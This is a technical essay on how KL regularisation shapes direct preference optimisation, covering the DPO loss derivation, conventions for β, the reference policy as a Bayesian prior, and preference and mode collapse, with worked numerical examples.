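# KL regularisation in direct preference optimisation: what it does beyond keeping training stable

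## The training objective, the reference policy and the KL weight

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred and one that the annotator rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the language model's responses. DPO skips both stages and trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a classification loss.

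Both methods start from the same objective, which rewards good responses and penalises moving away from a fixed starting model. The penalty uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It helps keep training stable, which is the usual explanation for it, but it also determines which models can score well on the objective and which scores best among those with equal reward. DPO's loss is derived from this objective but contains the penalty only indirectly.

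### Policies and preference pairs

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response y to the prompt x. The policy, π(y|x), is the language model treated as a distribution over complete responses.

The reference policy, π_ref, stays frozen during training. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a pretrained model further trained on example answers, and the policy being trained starts as a copy of it. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) point out in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL penalty therefore ties the policy to the model that DPO is supposed to improve.

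A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). In the textbook version of DPO, people label pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. Rafailov and colleagues used a set of 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic for which no SFT model was available. They created a reference by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the preferred responses, to bring it closer to whatever had produced the data. The labels can also come from a model. Liu and colleagues trained on about 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored.

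### Reverse and forward KL

The KL divergence in the objective averages the log-ratio of the two policies over responses drawn from the trained policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

This is the reverse KL. The forward KL averages log π_ref/π over responses drawn from the reference instead. With natural logarithms the unit of both is the nat. Both are zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise, but they can disagree about which of two policies is closer to the reference. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

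| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| Policy 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

For policy 1 the reverse KL is 0.89 × log(0.89/0.50) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.40) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.10), or 0.513 − 0.037 + 0, about 0.48 nats. Policy 1 has almost stopped producing B, which makes up 40% of the reference's responses. This has a large effect on the forward KL but little effect on the reverse KL, because B hardly ever appears among policy 1's own responses. Policy 2 has moved probability onto C, which is rare under the reference, and its reverse KL is larger than its forward KL.

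Reverse KL is therefore lenient about dropping responses and strict about adding ones that the reference rarely gives. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the standard labels for the two behaviours, "mode seeking" for reverse KL and "mode covering" for forward KL, and notes that training with the forward version can protect a model's diversity and its older capabilities. (Murphy is comparing the policy with an ideal target distribution there, rather than with the reference, but the asymmetry is the same.)

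The numbers are bigger for real responses because log-ratios add up over tokens. A reverse KL of 10 nats means that a typical response from the trained policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under that policy as under the reference. Over 200 tokens, this averages only 0.05 nats per token.

### The regularised objective and the Bradley-Terry model

Write r(x,y) for the reward, a number that stands for how good response y is. The regularised objective is

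$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with the KL averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is the KL weight, the price in units of reward of one nat of divergence. At β = 0.1, policy 1 in the table pays a penalty of 0.048.

Nobody observes r directly. What annotators supply is comparisons, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

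$$p(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 1/2, and a reward gap of 1 gives about 0.73. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the model as a convenient local approximation because real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the raters' instructions and disagreement about values. Under the model, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot reveal that constant.

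RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then maximises the regularised objective by reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses as it trains, and the KL penalty is estimated from those responses. Murphy lists several ways to estimate it. The simplest uses the log-ratio of each sampled response, which is correct on average but noisy. Another uses half the square of the log-ratio, which is less noisy but somewhat biased. All of them need samples from the current policy.

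### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues get rid of the reinforcement learning in four steps.

**1. Solve the objective exactly.** Fix a prompt, and suppose for the moment that π can be any distribution at all over responses. Dividing the objective by −β turns maximisation into minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

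Now define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* into the expression above gives KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The unique optimum is therefore π*, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

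This formula was already familiar in reinforcement learning, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

**2. Read the formula backwards.** Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward is a scaled log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference.

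**3. Cancel the partition function.** The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it drops out:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho^*(y_w)-\log\rho^*(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho^*(y)=\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The intractable sum is exactly the kind of per-prompt constant that comparisons cannot reveal.

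**4. Fit the policy.** Put the trainable policy π_θ, with parameters θ, in place of π* and choose θ to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Write h for the log-ratio margin,

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The DPO loss is then the average over the dataset of

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

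The quantity β log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the implicit reward. It replaces the separate reward model used in RLHF, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing rewards this way loses no generality. As long as π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, each family of rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt contains exactly one reward of this form.

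Zhao describes the margin h as a change in odds, which is probably the easiest way to think about it. If y_w is twice as probable as y_l under the reference policy, then h is zero when the ratio is also two under the trained policy, and positive only when it is higher.

### The gradient

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[g_w-g_l\big],\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

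Gradient descent moves against this, so the update is β σ(−βh) times the bracket. (Readers who check the original should use its main text. The derivation in the appendix has a sign slip inside σ.)

The first term in the bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response, and the second lowers that of the rejected response, y_l. The factor σ(−βh) is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that an annotator would prefer y_l. At the start the policy equals the reference, so h = 0 and every pair has weight 1/2. The weight is near 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong and near 0 for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the language model can degenerate. The leading β scales the whole gradient. Through σ, β also controls how quickly the weight falls as h grows. The weight reaches 0.1 when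 h is about 2.2/β, which is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.4 at β = 0.5.

The reference policy appears in this expression only through h, so for a given pair it affects only the size of the update, not its direction.

### The missing KL term

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" into the loss through the reference policy. That is a fair summary of the derivation, but DPO training never computes a KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues' sample code takes the log-probabilities of the two responses in each pair, under the policy and the reference, and combines them into βh. The policy generates no responses during training, and no step averages a log-ratio over the policy's own distribution.

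The three-response example shows that two policies can have the same loss but different reverse KL. Suppose the dataset for that prompt contains one pair, with A preferred to B. Policy 1 has h = 4.27 and, at β = 0.1, a loss of 0.50. A third policy with probabilities 0.089, 0.001 and 0.91 has the same ratio of A to B, and therefore the same margin and loss. Its reverse KL is 1.85 nats, compared with 0.48 for policy 1, because most of its probability is on C, which no annotator has compared with another response.

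Rafailov and colleagues measured KL as part of their evaluation. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, in 22 runs across several methods. Every 100 steps they recorded each policy's average reward and its reverse KL from the reference. DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The DPO loss therefore did very well in this setting on the objective it was derived from. But the setting was favourable, with a small model, prompts of two to eight tokens, and preference pairs sampled from the reference policy.

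### Two conventions for β

Throughout, β means the KL weight, and a larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference policy. Liu and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues also use it this way. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation.

Some papers describe the effect of β the opposite way. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) calls a larger β higher "alignment pressure" and describes β as inversely related to how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference. This reading is understandable because β multiplies the margin in the loss, so it seems to set how strongly the preferences count.

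For the policy that minimises the loss, β acts as a KL weight, because the same preferences move the policy further from the reference when β is smaller. Suppose annotators choose A over B in 75% of comparisons and the dataset records both outcomes in that proportion. Let h be the log of the factor by which the trained policy multiplies the reference's odds of A over B. The loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.75, which means h = 1.10/β. The factor is then 9 at β = 0.5 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1.

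The other reading may still be partly right for short runs. At h = 0 the gradient is proportional to β, so under plain gradient descent a larger β makes the first steps bigger, and a run that stops early might end up further from the reference. Optimisers that rescale their gradients, such as the RMSprop that Rafailov and colleagues used, remove much of this effect. Zhao also notes that a large β turns modest margins into confident predictions, which makes training more sensitive to noisy labels. These effects don't change the role of β in the objective, but anyone comparing papers needs to know whether "stronger" alignment means a larger or a smaller β before concluding that it helped or hurt.

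### What the stability account leaves out

The standard case for the KL penalty comes from RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues say that it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves diversity by stopping the policy from settling on a single high-reward answer. Zhao adds that it acts as a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move from a chosen centre. Without the penalty, optimisation can converge on a narrow set of responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

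Part of this case is weaker in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit and no reinforcement learning loop to go unstable, although the implicit reward can still be wrong about responses outside the data. But DPO's derivation still needs the penalty. With β = 0, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, whatever the rewards of the others. Many reward functions share that optimum, so step 2 cannot recover the reward from the policy. The penalty makes policies and rewards correspond one to one, up to the per-prompt constant.

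The formula for π* also shows that the KL penalty has two effects that have little to do with stable training. Because π* is π_ref reweighted by the reward, a response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward. And when two responses to the same prompt have equal reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under π_ref. Both effects are properties of the exact solution to the regularised objective. A policy trained on a finite set of preference pairs, with a loss that contains no KL term, may not have them.

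## Which policies the KL-regularised objective can reach

When the reward is known and the optimisation succeeds, the regularised objective favours π*, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses to a prompt, y₁, y₂ and y₃, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The most common answer is bad and the other two are equally good. At β = 1, exp(r/β) is 1 for y₁ and 2.718 for the others. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.815 and 0.544, which add up to Z = 1.859, and dividing by Z gives about 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. The same calculation at other values of β gives:

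| β | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.315 | 0.210 | 0.525 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.249 | 0.622 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1 | ln 2 = 0.693 |

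### One best policy for each β

Expected reward alone can have several maximisers because it is linear in the response probabilities. Always answering y₂, always answering y₃ and choosing between the two with a fair coin all score 1. The KL divergence is strictly convex, so a mixture of two different policies has a lower divergence than the average of their divergences. The divergence is log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats for always answering y₂ and log(1/0.2) = 1.61 for always answering y₃, but only 0.71 for the coin toss. Subtracting β times a strictly convex function from a linear one makes the objective strictly concave. It therefore has at most one maximiser, because a mixture of two would score higher than either.

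The algebra behind the DPO derivation also gives the exact amount by which any other policy falls short. Writing J for the regularised objective on one prompt,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

At β = 1, the optimal policy scores β log Z = 0.62 and the reference policy scores 0.5. The policy (0, 0.6, 0.4), which never gives the bad answer, scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so at this β eliminating the bad answer scores lower than not training at all.

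The optimal policy π* is unique as a distribution over responses, but many sets of network weights can represent the same distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π* may also lie outside the set of distributions that a given language model can represent. In that case, the best policies are those in the set with the lowest KL(π‖π*), and several might tie.

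### Reward gaps and rare responses

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}+\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\beta}$$

Under the optimal policy, the log-odds between two responses equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. In the example, the reference's odds of y₂ over y₁ are 0.6. They rise to 1.63 at β = 1 and to about 13,000 at β = 0.1.

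*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to show how sharp the optimum can be. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting in reinforcement learning, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. With DPO's usual β of 0.1, the same gap would multiply them by only about 2.7. But β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In DPO, the Bradley-Terry model fixes that scale by setting the reward gap between two responses equal to the log-odds that annotators prefer one to the other.

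Responses with zero probability under the reference stay at zero, since producing one would make the reverse KL infinite. But language models almost never assign a response exactly zero, so in practice the limit is a matter of price. Jensen's inequality gives Z(x) ≥ exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward on the prompt, and therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\;\le\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

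An excellent response might have a reward 5 above average but a reference probability of e⁻⁶⁰, which is not unusual for a long text. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy can raise that probability by a factor of at most e⁵⁰, to e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Sampling the response more often requires a lower β, a higher reward for it or a different reference policy.

A response that has almost no probability under the reference can also disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment in continuous control, where the reference is a policy fitted to demonstrations. The researchers fixed the reference's average action at a level that achieved 60% of optimal performance and varied only the spread of actions around it. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded and returns fell, because a very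 narrow reference puts a huge KL penalty on almost every alternative. Language models have discrete outputs and differ in many other ways, so this is an analogy more than evidence about DPO.

The support limit belongs to the reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a forward-KL penalty, β π_ref(y|x)/(Λ − r(x,y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Forward KL averages over the reference's responses, so it charges nothing directly for a response the reference never gives. Add a fourth response to the example, with zero reference probability and a reward of 2. At β = 1 the reverse-KL optimum ignores it, while the forward-KL optimum is (0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25). At β = 0.1 the forward-KL optimum gives the new response over 92% of the probability. (This happens only when the excluded response has a higher reward than anything the reference can produce.)

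### The penalty as a budget

The trust-region interpretation of the KL penalty starts from the problem of maximising expected reward subject to the constraint KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε. The Lagrangian of this problem is expected reward minus β(KL − ε), which differs from the regularised objective only by the constant βε. When the constraint binds, the solution is therefore π* for some β, and that β is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

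A little calculus shows which β goes with which budget. Let λ = 1/β and K(λ) = log Z, which is the log of the average of exp(λr) under the reference policy. The first derivative of K is the mean reward under π*, the second is the variance of reward under π*, and the KL divergence of π* from the reference is λK′(λ) − K(λ). Hence

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r)$$

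Dividing the first by the second gives 1/λ, which is β. At the optimum, a small increase in the KL budget raises the reward by β units per nat. Korbak and colleagues similarly describe β as setting how much reward justifies a given departure from the original model.

When β is large, π* is close to the reference and the variance hardly changes, so integrating from λ = 0 gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r)}{2\beta^2}$$

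The variance in the example is 0.25. The approximation gives 0.00125 nats at β = 10, which is almost exact, and 0.125 nats at β = 1, where the true value is 0.111. At β = 0.1 it fails, giving 12.5 nats when the true value cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. This limit is the negative log of the reference's total probability on the best responses.

With a fixed β, the optimal policy can move much further from the reference on some prompts than on others. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities as the first but rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.1. At β = 1, the optimal policy's KL from the reference is 0.0012 nats on this prompt and 0.111 on the first, about 90 times as large. A fixed β corresponds to a single limit on the average KL across prompts, and the policy moves furthest where rewards vary most. This is efficient if the variation reflects real differences in quality, but if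 it comes from errors in the reward, the largest moves are on the prompts where those errors are largest. Keeping the KL equal across prompts would require a separate β for each.

The same expansion gives the gain in reward, approximately Var(r)/β. Eliminating β leaves a gain of √(2 Var(r) KL), so reward should grow with the square root of the KL. In 2022, Bai and colleagues observed roughly this relationship throughout RLHF training, and Korbak and colleagues note that their own theory did not explain it. The expansion explains it for exact optima close to the reference policy. It is less clear whether it also explains a training run, because the intermediate policies need not be optimal for any β.

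Stopping training at a chosen KL also sets a budget, but it controls only how far the policy moves from the reference. Many policies lie 0.111 nats from the reference, and of these (0.27, 0.44, 0.29) has the highest expected reward. Finding that exact optimum might matter less than it seems to, because it has little value if the reward is wrong. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that, at the same KL, an explicit penalty gets more reward from the reward model than early stopping does, but no more true reward.

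### Choosing among equally good responses

Without a KL term, every policy that avoids y₁ is optimal in the example, however it divides its probability between y₂ and y₃.

Any positive β breaks the tie. Let S be the set of highest-reward responses, and consider a policy that produces only responses in S. Its divergence from the reference splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,y\in S)\big)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)$$

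The second part is the divergence that any policy must have if it gives no probability to responses outside S. The first is zero only when the policy divides its probability within S as the reference does. In the example, a split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the smallest total divergence, 0.693 nats, while an even split gives 0.714. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reward-maximising policy nearest to the reference. At β = 0 itself, all reward-maximising policies are equally good, so the objective no longer picks out one of them.

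A hard KL budget can leave policies tied that the penalty would separate. With a limit of 1 nat, for example, the 0.6/0.4 split and the even split both satisfy the constraint and receive the full reward. The budget and the penalty are equivalent only when the budget binds.

The strength of the penalty, β, does not affect the probability ratio of two responses with equal reward. In the table, y₂ is 1.5 times as probable as y₃ in every row. Even a small difference in reward makes the ratio depend on β. If the reward of y₃ rises from 1 to 1.1, its odds over y₂ become (2/3)exp(0.1/β). The two responses are then equally probable at β = 0.247. With a larger β, y₂ is more probable, as it is under the reference policy, and with a smaller one y₃ is. At β = 0.01, y₃ is almost 15,000 times as probable as y₂.

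GX-Chen and colleagues give the general rule that two responses have equal probability when β equals their reward gap divided by their gap in reference log-probability. They tested it on a policy over 100 tokens, with two good regions whose rewards were 0.75 and 1.0 and whose reference log-probabilities were about −4.05 and −5.95. The rule predicts that the two regions are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. The trained policy gave more probability to the region with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15, and to the region with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

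### The reference as a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues argue that the objective should be understood as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence supplied by the reward, and π* is the posterior. Dividing the objective by β gives log Z − KL(π‖π*), which statisticians maximise in variational inference to find a tractable approximation to a posterior.

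A sampling procedure makes the analogy concrete. It draws a response from the reference and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. Otherwise, it draws again. At β = 1, it always keeps y₂ and y₃ and keeps y₁ 37% of the time. Among the kept responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃ have probabilities 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29, the same as under the optimised policy. As β approaches zero, the procedure keeps only the highest-reward responses, which amounts to conditioning the reference on the response being one of them. The tie-breaking rule follows because conditioning on an event does not change the relative probabilities of the outcomes in it.

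Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue against treating a language model as an ordinary reinforcement learning policy. Maximising reward leads to what they call distribution collapse, in which the model loses diversity and produces only the top-scoring sequences. They say better exploration or a better reward would not help, because maximising even a perfect reward would have the same effect. They also note that methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution, without being equivalent to reinforcement learning, get results comparable to KL-regularised training. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence rather than because it maximises reward.

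This view is useful partly because it distinguishes specifying the wrong posterior from approximating the right one badly. But calling exp(r/β) evidence does not establish how strong that evidence should be. In ordinary Bayesian inference the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose, whereas developers usually set β by trying several values. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such choices. The account also does not justify the prior. A supervised fine-tuned model's preference for one good answer over another may reflect real knowledge or just the habits of whoever wrote the examples.

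### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to this influence of the reference. They want the policy to reproduce the proportions of human preferences on questions without a single correct answer. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model's odds of recommending apples over oranges should be 7 to 3. They call this preference matching, and it requires π(y|x) to be proportional to exp(r(x,y)). Under the regularised objective, the odds are instead

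$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p is the proportion of annotators who prefer y to y′. The two agree for every pair only if β = 1 and the reference is uniform, which no useful language model is.

This formula distorts preferences in two ways. One distortion comes from the reference and is present at every β and for every reward gap. At β = 1, a reference that picks apples 79% of the time turns a 70% preference for apples into about 90%. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference's odds are so lopsided that the optimum no longer reflects preferences for the option the reference rarely picks. The other comes from the exponent 1/β and needs a nonzero reward gap. With an even reference and β = 0.1, a 70% preference becomes 99.98%. Xiao and colleagues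 treat this separately, as bias from β.

Preference collapse, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, occurs with the KL penalty in place and because of it. A later summary, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), instead presents it as a theorem about what happens "without KL regularization", where the best policy always gives the highest-reward response. Xiao and colleagues do prove that result, but as a preliminary to explain why some regularisation is necessary.

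The difference affects which remedy to use. Suppose y is 99 times as likely as y′ under the reference policy, but only 40% of annotators prefer y. The optimal policy chooses y over y′ 98.5% of the time at β = 1, 63% at β = 0.1 and 3% at β = 0.05. Raising β to strengthen the penalty, which would be the obvious remedy on Raheja and Pochhi's version, moves the policy back towards the reference. A β of about 0.08 matches the annotators' 40% here, but another prompt would need a different value.

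Xiao and colleagues also argue that replacing KL with any other f-divergence, a broad family of measures that includes forward KL, cannot prevent preference collapse. This is mostly right, since the forward-KL optimum is also the reference multiplied by a function of the reward, and an uneven reference still skews it. But they also claim that a response with zero reference probability must keep zero probability, which is false for forward KL, as the fourth response in the example shows.

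Xiao and colleagues' evidence that reference models are this lopsided in practice is weaker than the theory. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from OPT-1.3B or Llama-2-7B and computed the reference model's probability of one, given that the answer was one of the two. Most of these values were near 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more spread out. They suggest that length may be the cause, since the probability of a text falls roughly exponentially with its length. That explanation weakens the link to minority opinions, because a long and a short answer can express the same opinion and still differ in probability by a factor of a billion. An opinion's share depends on the total probability of all the ways to express it.

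Removing the reference did not work in practice either. The objective then becomes reward plus entropy, where entropy is the average of −log π. Its optimum is exp(r)/Z, which matches preferences exactly and gives (0.16, 0.42, 0.42) in the example. But on OPT-1.3B, training with this objective produced degenerate text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is, lower being better) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and without a reference only the reward model steers the policy away from them. Xiao and colleagues therefore restored the reference for responses to which it assigns low probability and used entropy for the rest. On Llama-2-7B this lowered their measure of mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57. The outputs also had lower entropy than under the KL penalty, so matching preferences does not by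 itself keep a model diverse.

### Mode collapse

Researchers disagree about whether KL regularisation prevents a loss of diversity or causes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that it prevents mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of response. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, the unique optimum does too, so the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the objective is "designed to mode collapse".

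Both proofs are correct, but they use the word "collapse" differently. A response with probability 10⁻⁴³ has positive probability, but nobody will ever sample it. GX-Chen and colleagues require all high-reward responses to have high probability, not just positive probability. The optimum can fail to meet this requirement in two ways.

The first requires a reward gap and a small β. If good responses have slightly different rewards, the factor exp(Δr/β) concentrates the optimum on the best of them. Increasing β spreads the probability out again but returns some of it to bad responses. How quickly this happens depends on the direction of the KL. At β = 0.1 in the example, the reverse-KL optimum leaves 0.005% of its probability on y₁, while the forward-KL optimum leaves almost 5%. The forward-KL figure is higher because forward-KL probabilities fall in inverse proportion to Λ − r rather than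 exponentially.

If the rewards are exactly equal, as when a checker gives every correct answer to a maths problem a 1, the optimum keeps the reference's ratio between correct answers whatever the value of β. An answer that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer. This holds for both directions of KL, so the usual labels of "mode seeking" for reverse KL and "mode covering" for forward KL are a poor guide here. GX-Chen and colleagues explain that the labels apply when the policy is too inflexible to fit its target, as when a single bell curve has to approximate two peaks. A flexible policy can fit a target with two peaks by minimising either divergence, so the result depends on the target that the reward, reference and β define.

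"Designed to mode collapse" is a strong description of the second case. When rewards are equal, the objective preserves whatever diversity the reference had among correct answers. If the reference divides its probability evenly between two correct answers, so does the optimum. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* limits the claim to "common settings" such as weak regularisation and equal rewards, which is easier to defend.

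An entropy bonus would make the inherited ratio more even. With a weight η on entropy, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is proportional to π_ref^{β/(β+η)} exp(r/(β+η)). At η = β, the 0.6/0.4 split between y₂ and y₃ becomes roughly 0.55/0.45, but the reward also has less influence. Their own proposal instead changes the reward, giving every response above a quality threshold a bonus that exactly offsets its lower reference probability. At β = 1, y₃ would receive 1 + log(0.3/0.2) = 1.41, and the optimum would be (0.23, 0.38, 0.38).

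One experiment tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The prompt asked for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. Under ordinary KL regularisation, with β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one run converged on a single answer, usually the 1 that the base model preferred. With the modified reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The result supports their remedy but does not quite confirm their account of the cause. The exact optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. It would not have eliminated either number or favoured 2, so the training process must have contributed to the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the pursuit of expected reward itself, which under idealised learning dynamics pushes a policy towards a few outcomes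 even when others are equally good. On that account, the KL term only opposes this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

The shortfall formula suggests why the opposition is so weak. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers y₂ scores only β × log(1/0.6), about 0.51β, below the optimum. At β = 0.001 that is 0.0005 units of reward, which noise in training could easily hide. The objective has a unique optimum for every positive β, but when β is this small, a policy can drop half of its good answers and still score almost as well as the optimum.

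## When the reference policy's preferences survive training

A policy can be optimal for the regularised objective and still give the rejected response more probability than the preferred one. The log-odds of y_w over y_l under a policy π are d = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and the reward gap is Δr = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l). By the earlier formula for log-odds, the optimal policy has d* = d_ref + Δr/β, so it ranks the pair correctly only if d_ref > −Δr/β. A positive reward gap always raises the log-odds of y_w over y_l, but not by enough to correct the ranking if the reference policy favours y_l by log-odds of Δr/β or more.

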